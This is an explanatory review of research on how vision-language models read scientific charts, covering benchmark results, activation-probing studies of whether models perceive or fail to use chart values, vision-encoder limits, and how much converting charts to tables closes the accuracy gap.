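The best-known result on difficult scientific charts is now dated. GPT-4o scored 47.1% on CharXiv's reasoning questions and people scored 80.5%, according to *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding*. *CURV* (2026) used 60 CharXiv questions to test how much of GPT-4o's difficulty came from reading the charts. GPT-4o answered 43.3% correctly when it replied immediately and 53.3% when it reasoned first. When people supplied the relevant visual information, those scores rose to 61.7% and 86.7%.

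When GPT-4o was allowed to reason, the supplied information reduced its errors from 28 to 8. Most of its errors on these charts depended on something it had failed to read, although the information may also have indicated which parts of the chart mattered. The sample is small, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

*BEAR-Bench* (Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2026) tests models from 2026 on 1,000 multi-step questions, in English and Russian, about crowded pages from business and scientific documents. On the 359 pages with figures, Qwen3.5-397B scored 65.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 55.7%. The two leading models scored about 75% over all the pages, so figures seem harder than average, though a question about a page with a figure does not necessarily depend on a chart.

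Chubarova and colleagues sorted 62 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors and found that in most of them the model misread text or visual attributes, or took evidence from the wrong place on the page. They counted misread chart values as a separate category. The leading models' accuracy did not fall steadily as questions required more steps, which also suggests that the main limit is perception rather than reasoning.

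Shrinking the images sharply reduced the accuracy of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, from 49.6% at full size to 33.0% at half the width and height and 4.7% at a quarter. The pages contain about 12 times as much text as ChartQA's images, so shrinking would probably reduce accuracy less for a single large chart. But answering a question about one small chart in a photo of a whole report page is a much harder task than ChartQA.

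Companies have since released stronger models than those tested in WB-ChartExtract or BEAR-Bench. OpenAI announced *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026, and in November the blogger thezvi compared its successors, GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. None of these models seems to have a published score on WB-ChartExtract. GPT-6 Astra's 95.9% on ChartGalaxy++ infographics is the strongest recent result on charts, but those images contain many printed numbers, so a model could score that well without being able to read the value of an unlabelled bar to within 1%.

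General tests of vision offer indirect evidence. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They built the test from questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong. The top five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, frontier models had improved significantly on the test over the previous six months.

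A model that usually reads a single value correctly may still make errors when extracting a whole table, because it has to read every value correctly. If a model reads each value acceptably 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all four bars of the example right 89% of the time. For a line chart with three countries and 30 years, it will get all 90 values right only about 6% of the time.

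The newest models still often fail on harder images. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which also covers images in general, counting accuracy ranged from 4.6 to 27.5% across models, including GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also did worse than Qwen3.8-Max at perceiving colours, which a reader needs to do to match a line to its legend. A model that picks the wrong line because of its colour can be off by any amount, even if it reads the axis precisely.

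## Does the model fail to see the values, or fail to use them?

When a model reads bar B as 71 instead of 48, its activations (the vectors it computes on the way to an answer) may lack the correct height, or they may contain it and a later step fails to use it. Both faults produce the same wrong answer but need different repairs. A missing height calls for a better vision encoder, while an unused one calls for changes to the language model or to how the encoder feeds into it.

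Kumar, Ho and colleagues argue in *Encoded but Not Routed* that models take in charts well enough but fail to use that information. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, found faults in both steps and concluded that the vision encoder is still a critical limit.

### Reading a model's activations

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of several dozen layers. Each layer gives every token a new vector, which can draw on the tokens before it. A linear probe takes one of these vectors, h, multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, and turns the total into a probability, for instance that a claim about a chart is true:

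p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on examples with known answers, leave the model unchanged, and test the probe on other examples. If the probe does well, the activations contain something correlated with the right answer.

Kumar and colleagues probed two kinds of vector. Last-token activations come from the end of the prompt, where the model starts its reply. Averaged activations are the mean over all image and text tokens in the prompt. If a probe succeeds on the averaged activations but fails on the last-token activations, the information may be present in the model but not at the position where the reply begins.

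They scored the probes mainly by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives two true claims scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two false claims scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The true claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

They also compared the image's share of the last token's attention with its share of the prompt. If 800 of the prompt's 1,000 tokens come from the image, a proportional share of attention would be 80%, and 8% would be a tenth of that.

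### Probes that beat the model

The study covers three open models and the 162 claims of SciTabAlign+, the set on which models did much better from tables than from charts. For each claim, Kumar and colleagues fitted a probe on the other 161 and tested it on that claim. They repeated this at every layer and reported the result from the best layer.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B |
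|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, last token, table | 72.7% | 83.4% | 72.2% |
| AUROC, last token, basic bar chart | 61.9% | 72.2% | 63.3% |
| AUROC, averaged, basic bar chart | 88.3% | 88.9% | 86.8% |
| Model's own accuracy, basic bar chart | 66.0% | 68.5% | 56.2% |

Probes on the last token's activations did better with tables than with charts. Probes on averaged activations did better with charts, with AUROCs of 84 to 89%, compared with 65 to 70% for tables. The most striking result was for InternVL3-8B on basic bar charts, where a probe on averaged activations classified 134 of the 162 claims correctly (82.7%), while the model itself got 91 right, hardly better than guessing. For all three models, the probe on averaged activations beat the model itself on every kind of chart, but not on tables.

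At the final layer, the Qwen models gave image tokens only 4 to 11% of the attention they would get if it were spread evenly across all tokens. InternVL gave them 93% of that amount and still did worst on charts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Qwen largely ignores the chart when it forms a verdict, while InternVL attends to the chart but doesn't use its contents in the verdict.

The ordinary prompt already asked the models to think step by step. The request for written reasoning, which lowered Qwen 7B's accuracy and raised InternVL's, also told them to describe the chart's values first and then judge the claim from that description alone. It lowered Qwen 32B's accuracy too, by 4.9 points. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Qwen invents a description of a chart it has not attended to, while InternVL can describe the chart but does not do so unprompted.

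Some of Qwen's loss must have come from replies that contained no usable verdict, because Qwen 7B scored higher on macro-F1 (52.4) than on accuracy (45.7%) after describing the chart. Macro-F1 cannot exceed accuracy when every reply contains one of the two labels.

### Can the probes bear this conclusion?

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that probes and attention show correlation and cannot prove that a model uses the information. They also acknowledge that choosing the best layer by its score on the test claims inflates the figures. Neither this selection nor the small sample of 162 claims is likely to explain InternVL's result. The 95% confidence interval for the probe's accuracy is about 76% to 88%, well above the model's 56.2%. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random 1,000 times, probe accuracy averaged 50% and never exceeded 66%.

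The high scores for averaged chart activations are harder to trust. Kumar and colleagues take them as a sign that chart information is spread across many tokens, while table information is concentrated at the end. But the chart probes did well at every layer, including the earliest, where little information from the chart is likely to have reached the claim's tokens. A linear probe on averaged activations from those early layers should not be able to classify claims.

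If A is taller than B in one chart and B is taller in another, pairing each chart with the claims "A is greater than B" and "B is greater than A" gives two true combinations and two false ones. Before the chart and claim have mixed, the probe's score is a number for the chart plus a number for the claim. The two true combinations contain each chart and each claim once, and so do the two false ones, so their total scores are equal. No choice of weights can therefore put both true combinations above both false ones.

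The probe may have learned a shortcut, because many of the claims share a chart. Ho and colleagues report that the 162 claims concern only 70 sets of results, an average of more than two claims per chart. The image comes before the claim in the prompt, and tokens in these models draw only on what precedes them, so the image tokens have identical activations for every claim about the same chart. These tokens also dominate the average. When one claim is left out of the training data, another claim about the same chart usually remains in it.

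If claims about the same chart tend to share a label, a probe can do well by recognising the chart. Kumar and colleagues used a fifth of the training data to set each probe's "direction", which may mean reversing any probe that does worse than chance. If so, a probe that repeats the label of a neighbouring claim about the same chart could do well even when the labels tend to differ, because the reversal would turn its wrong answers into right ones.

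Shuffling the labels would not reveal this shortcut, because it also breaks any link between charts and labels. The probes that Kumar and colleagues trained on claims alone would not reveal it either, because they were given no charts. The missing tests are a probe given only the chart, which should do no better than chance, and a probe tested on charts that do not appear in its training data.

Repetition might also explain why charts score higher than tables with averaged activations. Tables repeat too, but where a table has fewer tokens than an image, the claim makes up more of the average, so neighbouring claims look less alike. The table results may also cover a different set of claims. Qwen 7B's table accuracy of 67.5% is impossible with 162 claims, since 109 correct would give 67.3% and 110 would give 67.9%, but it matches 251 correct out of 372, the size of the full table set.

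The weak results at the last token could also come from the choice of token rather than a fault in the model. The printed prompt asks the model to think before it answers, so the verdict comes many words after the end of the prompt. If the probes used the same prompt, they tested the model before it had begun reasoning. Even in models that answer immediately, the last token can carry little of the relevant information. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that replacing the last token's activations left 90 to 98% of outputs unchanged across nine vision-language models, because visual information was spread over the whole sequence.

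A model may have used the image even if attention to it is low at the final layer. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, copied activations from a model's run on one image into its run on another to see which tokens changed the answer. When Qwen3-VL-4B judged where one object stood relative to another, the information moved from the image tokens to the question's tokens in the middle layers. After that, changing the image tokens had no effect. The last token could therefore still have received the visual information it needed if it attended only to the question's tokens.

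### A larger test with a smaller gap

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) used far more data in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*. They trained probes on 74,913 yes-or-no questions about FigureQA charts and tested them on another 6,111, all chosen because a small Qwen model had got them wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 63.3% correctly, and the best probe on its last-token activations reached 70.5%. So the model left some information unused, but the gap was only 7 points, compared with 26 for InternVL.

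The pattern across tokens was also the reverse of the one in *Encoded but Not Routed*. In most of the models and tasks that Kawasaki and colleagues tested, the last token gave the best results, and averages over the image tokens stayed close to chance. The near-chance results are unsurprising, since the image tokens came before the question and could not reflect it.

Charts also had the smallest gap of the four tasks in the study. On the other three, which were recognising colours and shapes, spotting misspelt words and identifying parts of a page, probes beat the same model's answers by about 25 points. Probes reached almost 93% on colours and shapes and on parts of a page, but only 70.5% on charts. This lower score suggests that the answer to a chart question is often absent from the activations, or present only in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

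Fine-tuning the language model raised its accuracy on the chart questions to 70.3% at best, and the corresponding probe's accuracy to 74.5%. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so the model had not been using some of the information the encoder already supplied.

### Evidence for a limit in the encoder

Liu and colleagues approached the problem by changing the encoder. They used the version of CLIP found in many LLaVA models. CLIP is an image model trained to match pictures with captions. First they tested whether it could pick out a chart's correct caption from several similar but false ones. For example, one correct caption stated that 76.3% of children in Malawi were anaemic in 1991, while a false version stated 40.6%. CLIP chose correctly 25.5% of the time, against 21.3% for random choice. On FigureQA it did no better than chance.

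Liu and colleagues then trained two improved versions of the encoder on about 8 million captions, mostly of charts. One learned only from correct captions, and the other also learned to reject false ones. They built each encoder into two LLaVA models, with language models of 13 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, and trained these on 250,000 chart examples. The scores below are averages over several chart benchmarks, from runs where this training also updated the encoder.

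| Vision encoder | Choosing the caption | LLaVA, 13B | LLaVA, 3.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 25.5% | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Trained on correct captions | 41.5% | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| Trained on correct and false captions | 51.4% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

The best encoder added 2.6 points to the larger model and 5.0 to the smaller one. The gains were largest on FigureQA and DVQA, but the larger model's scores on ChartBench, a separate chart benchmark, fell slightly.

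The same experiments also show that a model can fail to use much of the information in its encoder's output. With the original CLIP encoder frozen, chart training raised the 13B model's average from 25.9% to 53.2%. On FigureQA the trained model reached 78.4%, although CLIP alone had chosen captions at chance level. CLIP's activations evidently held much information that the caption test, which depends on a simple similarity score, could not detect. Some of the 27-point gain probably came from learning the style of the questions and answers, but a randomly initialised encoder did not work at all, so the model was getting real information from CLIP.

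To find out whether more training could make up for a weaker encoder, Liu and colleagues trained separate models on 800,000 examples from PlotQA and from DVQA. With the original CLIP, accuracy on the easier DVQA questions reached 95%. The improved encoder's lead started at more than 4 to 6 points, depending on the questions, and shrank to about 1 point on PlotQA and easy DVQA and 4 points on hard DVQA. Much of its early advantage therefore came from making information easier to extract. The remaining lead is better evidence that the original CLIP was losing information, although more training might have reduced it further.

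The improved encoders were also trained on millions of captions that Liu and colleagues made from the questions and answers in these datasets' training portions. Some of the encoders' advantage may come from this extra training, since the language model never received those captions in the comparison with the original CLIP.

*Bar-JEPA* (2026) reports a sharper contrast between encoders. Its system extracts values from bar charts by attaching a decoder to an encoder. With an encoder not trained on charts, it recovered no values from real charts. After the encoder was trained on charts, relaxed accuracy reached 42%. This difference is consistent with a limit in the encoder, but the decoder might instead have failed to read information the encoder had captured, as untrained LLaVA did with CLIP.

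### Where the accounts conflict

Part of the disagreement is over what "perception" means. Liu and colleagues include extracting information from the encoder's vectors, so they consider a language model that cannot do this to have a perception problem. Kumar and colleagues would call this a failure of use rather than perception. Both groups agree, based on the 27-point gain, that information can be present but unused.

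Kumar and colleagues say the failure is not one of encoding, which implies that a better encoder would help little. Liu and colleagues found that a better encoder helped even after extensive training of the language model. But the two studies used different encoders. The CLIP version splits a 336 × 336 pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide. If the four-bar chart is shrunk to that size, the tops of A and B are about 13 pixels apart, just under one patch. Newer models often take in more detail, so the encoder may limit them less.

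Both explanations could also hold for the same model on different questions, because its activations can contain a rough height without an exact one. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025), probes recovered the positions of points in scatter plots with 100% accuracy from the vision encoders of three models. Accuracy was lower in the language model layers of Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, but fell only a little in those of InternVL3. When the models listed the points in their answers, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision got about 20% right on the most crowded plots, while InternVL3 remained nearly perfect. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to a failure in passing information from the encoder to the language model.

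That is good evidence of lost or unused information, and the probes had to handle combinations of coordinates missing from their training data. But every point had whole-number coordinates, on axes that ran from 0 to 8. One step corresponds to 10 units on the four-bar chart, where A and B would both round to 50, so an encoder could pass this test perfectly without preserving the difference between 52 and 48. The model's ability to tell that D is greater than C would then depend on how it uses its activations, while its ability to tell that A exceeds B by 4 would depend on whether the encoder captured the heights precisely enough.

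Models can use chart values in their answers in simple cases. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che studied InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models that gave little final-layer attention to charts in the claims study. Both read about 97% of the values correctly from plain synthetic bar charts. They ran a model on two charts that differed only in the height of one bar, then copied activations from one run into the other. This method, called activation patching, tests which activations the model uses, because copying them changes the answer only if the answer depends on them.

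Each patch was scored by how far it moved the model's preference from one chart's answer to the other's, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. Copying the tokens around the top of the bar scored 0.78 for Qwen and 0.94 for InternVL, while copying those for the unchanged body of the bar scored 0.33 and 0.49. Another test combined the bar's height from one chart with the axis scale from a second. Qwen favoured the value implied by the combination in 91% of cases, and InternVL did so in almost all.

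So Qwen 7B can use a bar's height in its answer. If it fails to when it checks scientific claims, the failure must depend on the task or the chart. Niu and colleagues kept only cases that both models had answered correctly, so their results cannot show what goes wrong when a model answers incorrectly, as in the composition failures in the three-part test on ChartQA.

### An experiment that could decide

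The most informative questions would be those that a model answers correctly from the gold table but incorrectly from the chart. For each one, researchers could first train probes to recover the bars' values, rather than the verdict, and test them on charts not used in training. They would need both linear and more flexible probes, because CLIP's caption scores show how much a simple measure can miss. If no probe could recover the values precisely enough to answer the question, the encoder would be the likely cause of the error.

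Where the values were present, the next step would be to move them within the model without adding any information. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, using matched image and text tasks such as counting objects in a picture and counting words in a list. They found that image activations came to resemble text activations only in the later layers, too late for the remaining layers to make full use of them. Copying the image activations from later layers back into earlier ones closed about a third of the accuracy gap between the formats, on average, with no further training.

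Nikankin and colleagues did not test charts. If their activation-copying procedure corrected answers about charts, the encoder must have supplied the information the model needed, because every copied activation came from the model's own run on the same image. Copying activations from a chart with different values should then change the answer to match that chart, which would rule out a general boost in accuracy. If the procedure failed but a sharper encoder corrected the same answers, and the language model had been trained equally with both encoders, the evidence would favour a limit in the encoder.

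Blocking the last token's attention to the image would be less informative. Salazar and colleagues found that models could switch to another route when researchers blocked the usual one, so the answer could stay the same even if the model normally uses the blocked route.

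## How much of the gap closes when the chart is first converted to a table?

In one test on ChartQA, four small models first wrote down the relevant values from each chart, then answered from those values. This closed between 50% and 78% of the accuracy gap between charts and tables. Other tests found smaller gains, and some found losses. Conversion lets a model reason from text, but it cannot correct the value of a bar that the model has misread. The benefit also depends on how well the model answers directly from the chart.

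### Measuring the share

A pipeline, in this context, is any method that extracts the data from a chart in one step and answers from the extracted data in another. Its benefit can be expressed as a share of the table-chart gap:

share of gap closed = (pipeline − direct) / (gold table − direct)

Each term is an accuracy on the same questions, and "direct" means answering from the chart image. If a model scores 70% from charts, 90% from gold tables and 85% from tables it extracted itself, the pipeline closes 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap.

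The share of the gap closed can exceed 100%. The gold table for the four-bar chart has no column for shade, but a model converting the chart could add one and then use it to find the value of the darkest bar. A pipeline can also beat the gold-table score for reasons unrelated to the table, if it uses a stronger model for the reasoning or lets the model write out more steps.

The share of the gap closed is negative when conversion lowers accuracy overall. This can happen when a model could have compared two bars correctly from the image, but first converts them to values that put them in the wrong order.

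A small gap makes the share unreliable. If the gap is 2 points and the pipeline happens to gain 3, the share is 150%. If direct accuracy is as high as accuracy from the gold table, there is no gap to close, so the share is meaningless.

Many studies of chart-to-table conversion don't report a score for answering from the gold table. When the pipeline scores higher than answering directly from the image, using 100% as the gold-table score gives a lower limit for the share of the gap that conversion closes, because no score can exceed 100%.

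### DePlot's gains and its change of reasoner

DePlot, which Liu and colleagues released in December 2022, is a small network of 282 million parameters that turns a chart into a linearised table. This is a table written as one string of text, with vertical bars between cells and a line-break marker between rows. They trained it on pairs of charts and tables, a third from PlotQA, a third from ChartQA and a third generated by software.

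The rest of the pipeline is an ordinary text prompt containing one worked example, DePlot's table, and the question. A large language model then reasons in words or writes a short Python program for an interpreter to run. For the best results, Liu and colleagues sampled ten answers with each method and took the most common one.

One ChartQA question asks for the difference between Mauritania's share and the combined shares of Indonesia and Ireland. Using DePlot's table, the language model added 2.88 and 2.33 to get 5.21, subtracted 4.15 and correctly answered 1.06. MatCha, the best earlier model, answered 0.07 from the image.

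MatCha answers directly and had trained on thousands of questions from each dataset. These are its scores and those of several pipelines that all used DePlot's tables:

| Method | ChartQA, human-written | ChartQA, machine-generated | PlotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatCha, from the image | 38.2% | 90.2% | 91.5% |
| DePlot + GPT-3, in words | 36.5% | 37.3% | 41.6% |
| DePlot + FlanPaLM, in words | 57.8% | 76.7% | 48.1% |
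| DePlot + FlanPaLM, in words, ten votes | 62.2% | 78.8% | 53.9% |
| DePlot + Codex, in code, ten votes | 61.6% | 91.8% | 64.3% |
| DePlot + FlanPaLM and Codex, twenty votes | 67.6% | 91.0% | 66.6% |

The best pipeline raised accuracy on the human-written questions from MatCha's 38.2% to 67.6%, but it also used much larger models. MatCha is a small chart model, while FlanPaLM has 540 billion parameters and Codex about 175 billion. With GPT-3 reasoning in words, the pipeline scored slightly below MatCha. The best pipeline scored 31 points higher than the GPT-3 version with the same tables, because it changed the language model and the way it reasoned. Tables gave strong text-only models access to charts at a time when few strong models could take images, but this result doesn't show how much a given model gains from having a table instead of a chart.

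On PlotQA, the best pipeline scored 66.6%, far below MatCha's 91.5%. Poor extraction is unlikely to be the main reason, since DePlot's tables scored 94.2 out of 100 on RMS F1, which measures how well labels and values match. Liu and colleagues give two other reasons. PlotQA's questions come from a limited set of templates, which MatCha had learned from many examples and the language models had not. Some questions also ask about colour or other visual features that the tables leave out.

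These results are not enough to calculate how much of the gap DePlot closes, because Liu and colleagues did not give FlanPaLM or Codex the gold tables. Gold-table scores from the 2022 ChartQA experiments can't serve as the upper limit either, because the best of them, 61.8%, is lower than the 64.2% that MatCha averaged over both kinds of ChartQA question from the images alone.

DePlot's accuracy also depended heavily on how closely a chart resembled its training data. On ten charts from a different source, its RMS F1 was 78, and nearby text such as source notes interfered with the conversion. By 2025, a general model answering directly from the image could beat it. In tests by Kaur and colleagues on ChartBench, whose charts mostly lack printed values, GPT-4o scored 54.5% this way and DePlot scored 41.4%.

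### One model in two calls

Wang and colleagues, who devised the Extract, Solve and Direct tests, ran a cleaner comparison in September 2026 by using the same model to read the chart and to answer the question. In the first call, the model received the chart and the question and extracted the two values it needed. In the second, it answered from those values without the image. Nobody corrected the values between calls, and the models had no extra training.

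| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Molmo2-O-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | MiniCPM-V 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer from the chart | 63.5% | 58.0% | 66.6% | 61.6% |
| Extract, then answer | 75.1% | 79.7% | 90.7% | 82.1% |
| Answer from correct values (Solve) | 86.8% | 94.3% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| Share of gap closed | 50% | 60% | 78% | 56% |

The last row is calculated from the published accuracies; Wang and colleagues do not report it. The calculation uses Solve as the ceiling instead of accuracy from a gold table.

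The pipeline gained 12 to 24 points, and its design almost guaranteed a gain. The models always gave the same output for the same input, so a model that had passed Extract and Solve on a question would pass both again in the pipeline. The pipeline therefore corrected every composition failure, as Wang and colleagues point out. InternVL closed the largest share of the gap because its extraction was the most accurate and three quarters of its errors were composition failures.

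Converting the chart to a table also made the models miss some questions they had answered correctly from the chart. Molmo had answered 147 questions correctly in Direct despite failing Extract or Solve. Based on the published counts, the pipeline got at most 84 of these right, so it missed at least 63. These may include lucky guesses and comparisons that Molmo could make from the image but not from the values it wrote down.

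Accuracy from a gold table would probably be lower than Solve accuracy, which would make the share of the gap closed higher. But the pipeline's task was easier than DePlot's, because the model had the question when it read the chart and needed only two values, while DePlot had to extract the whole table without the question.

On charts without printed values, the first call would make more errors and the second would inherit them.

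### Writing the values before the answer

Two calls take longer than one, and the model has to be told to make them. Wang and colleagues also trained the four models to do both steps in a single reply, a method they call State Realization Tuning. The "state" is the set of values needed to answer the question. If the question asks for the difference between A and B, the model learns to write the values, "52, 48", and then the answer, "4".

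Training used 9,993 questions of the same three kinds as the test. It changed only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the language model, and left the vision encoder unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared this training with ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to write only the answer, and with two controls. One control replaced the values with a fixed placeholder to test whether a longer reply was enough. The other put the values after the answer to test whether learning to report them was enough.

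| What the model learned to write | Qwen | Molmo | InternVL | MiniCPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 85.1% | 77.3% | 87.7% | 72.8% |
| Placeholder, then answer | 85.8% | 75.7% | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| Answer, then values | 85.1% | 79.4% | 87.4% | 73.0% |
| Values, then answer | 91.7% | 91.5% | 94.0% | 86.0% |

Both controls did about as well as training on the answer alone, but writing the values before the answer added 6 to 14 points. A language model writes from left to right, so values written after the answer cannot affect it. The order mattered more than the extra information in the training examples.

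Training changed more than the order of the steps. Qwen extracted both values correctly 81.1% of the time in the original Extract test and 89.1% of the time in the trained model's replies. Even training with answers alone raised Qwen's accuracy from 63.5% to 85.1%, perhaps partly by teaching it the required reply format for comparisons. Qwen's final score of 91.7% closes 121% of the gap to the untrained model's Solve accuracy. The figure exceeds 100% because the trained model is better at the task than the untrained model that set the ceiling.

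Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the chart. In each run of 1,077 questions, a trained model gave at most 10 wrong answers after writing the correct values. When it wrote wrong values, it still answered correctly in 24 to 31% of cases, which is possible because a comparison can be right even when a bar is misread.

Arithmetic became a larger problem with three values. On questions such as A plus B minus C, a separately trained version of Qwen scored 67.7% when it wrote the values first and 32.3% when it wrote only the answer. It wrote all three values correctly on 245 of the 291 questions but answered 48 of those incorrectly. The format left no room for an intermediate sum, so the model had to compute the result from three numbers in one step.

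Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *In-Depth and In-Breadth*, found a smaller benefit with a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it on several tasks, including writing out a chart's data in JSON and then answering from both the JSON and the image. On ChartQA's human-written questions, the model scored 52.3% when it answered directly and 57.0% when the prompt told it to extract the data first. On machine-generated questions, it scored about 87.6% either way. This fits the idea that conversion helps mainly when a question needs several steps, since the human-written questions are harder. There is no gold-table score, but because such a score could not exceed 100%, extraction closed at least about 10% of the gap on the human-written questions.

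Conversion can also help train a model that answers from the image without converting it. In *ChartReasoner* (2025), Jia, Xu and colleagues trained a separate model to convert charts into code for ECharts, a library for drawing charts on web pages. The code can record colours and layout as well as numbers. They converted the charts from existing question sets, then gave the code and questions to DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, which wrote out solutions. They kept the solutions with correct answers, about 140,000 in total, and used them to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason from the image.

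The trained model receives only the chart and the question, so its scores do not measure how well a model answers from code. The gains over the original Qwen were modest:

| Benchmark | Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| ChartBench | 54.1% | 55.2% |
| EvoChart-QA | 46.8% | 48.1% |
| ChartQAPro | 36.6% | 40.0% |

On real charts, 92.4% of the converter's programs ran, but the redrawn charts averaged only 4.3 out of 10 for visual similarity to the originals, as rated by GPT-4V, an older vision-language model. Discarding solutions with wrong answers probably removed many of the bad conversions but also left fewer examples of the charts that were hardest to convert.

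### When conversion lowers accuracy

*InterChart* (Iyengar, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) tested converting charts to tables on questions about simple charts, including bar charts, line charts and box plots. Three models extracted tables and then answered from them with step-by-step reasoning. They also answered from the chart images, both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Chart, immediate answer | Chart, step by step | Own table, step by step |
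|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.2% | 71.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.2% | 59.9% | 50.1% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 52.2% | 52.7% | 33.8% |

Converting the chart to a table first appears to raise Gemini's score by 4.7 points compared with answering immediately, but lowers it by 1.7 points compared with reasoning step by step from the chart. The second comparison is fairer because both methods let the model write out its working. In that comparison, conversion lowered all three models' scores, and MiniCPM's fell by almost 19 points.

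Iyengar and colleagues conclude that converting the chart to a table improves accuracy in many cases. Their evidence is that Gemini's tables led to better answers than DePlot's, which scored 54.3%. This compares two conversion pipelines with each other, but not with answering directly from the chart. The tables' poor results are also surprising, because software had generated about three quarters of the questions from tables.

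DePlot scored low partly because its tables lacked context. Even when every number in a table is correct, a model may be unable to identify what the numbers measure. When Iyengar and colleagues used Gemini to add titles to DePlot's tables, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 63.2%.

The same baseline problem affects the two-call results on ChartQA. Wang and colleagues compared the pipeline with direct answers in which the model was not allowed to show any working, so part of the 12 to 24 point difference may come from letting the model write something down. Their placeholder control shows that the length of the reply does not explain the difference in trained models, but ordinary written reasoning might have worked as well as a separate extraction step.

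Asking for the values within one reply can also widen the gap. *Encoded but Not Routed* tested a prompt that told models to describe a chart and then judge a claim from the description, which amounts to an informal conversion. The table scores that Ho and colleagues measured on the same set of claims can serve as a rough ceiling. By macro-F1, the prompt closed about 30% of the gap for InternVL3-8B, but widened it by about 18% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and about 96% for the 7B version. Some of the 7B model's loss came from replies without a usable verdict, so the 96% figure overstates how badly it read the charts.

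Keeping the chart in the prompt alongside the extracted values may not reliably protect against extraction errors. Wang and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving models the chart together with wrong values chosen to lead to a wrong answer. The chart contained enough information to expose the error, but the models often followed the text. Qwen answered correctly 45.7% of the time and Molmo 38.4%, compared with 85.4% and 92.1% when the typed values were correct.

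On ChartMimic+, the set of claims written about existing charts, 6 of the 12 models that Ho and colleagues tested scored higher with the gold table alone than with the table and chart together. Most of these were smaller or weaker models. Without the image, however, a model cannot check anything that the table omits.

### Getting better values into the table

A capable model seldom gets the table's layout wrong when the chart is simple. He et al. asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to convert 200 ChartQA charts to CSV, half with a single series and half with several. The table had the right rows, columns and headers in 97% of cases. On unlabelled charts, the values are much harder to get right than the layout, and two methods try to improve them.

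Berkane and colleagues extract a table from the same chart up to 20 times and combine the results. Their program matches rows and columns with similar names, drops any that appear in fewer than 20% of the tables, and takes the median value for each cell. It stops early once the combined table is stable.

The median protects the result from occasional large errors. If five extractions give bar B as 47, 48, 48, 49 and 71, the median is 48 but the mean is 52.6. In a test with Llama 4 Scout on WB-ChartExtract, the set of charts without printed values, taking the median raised RMS F1 from 30.4 to 33.1, while taking the mean raised it only to 30.5.

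| Model | One extraction | Combined extractions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 35.1 | 43.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30.4 | 33.1 |
| TinyChart | 28.6 | 29.4 |
| DePlot | 23.1 | 24.6 |

These are RMS F1 scores on WB-ChartExtract. The gains are mostly small, and for the three general models the method costs roughly 4 to 16 times as much as a single extraction, depending on the model and dataset. The method cannot correct an error that a model makes every time, such as a misplaced baseline. Disagreement between extractions is a weak sign of a bad table, with a correlation with RMS F1 of about −0.3 to −0.4.

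Berkane and colleagues did not ask questions about the combined tables, so the effect of combining them on answers is unknown. If reading errors in the four-bar chart were independent with a standard deviation of 2.5%, the chance of calculating A minus B to within 5% of its true value would rise from 9% with single readings to just under 30% with medians of 16. Even in this favourable case, most answers about the difference between two close bars would still be off by more than 5%.

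ChartAgent, the system that Kaur and colleagues built, measures the image with software instead of asking GPT-4o to estimate values. GPT-4o first checks whether the values are printed on the chart and, if they are, answers directly. Otherwise, it calls tools in a loop of up to 15 steps. The tools find the axis ticks, match colours to the legend, isolate bars or pie slices, and interpolate between ticks. They draw their results on the chart so that GPT-4o can check them and try again if a bar has come out with a negative height.

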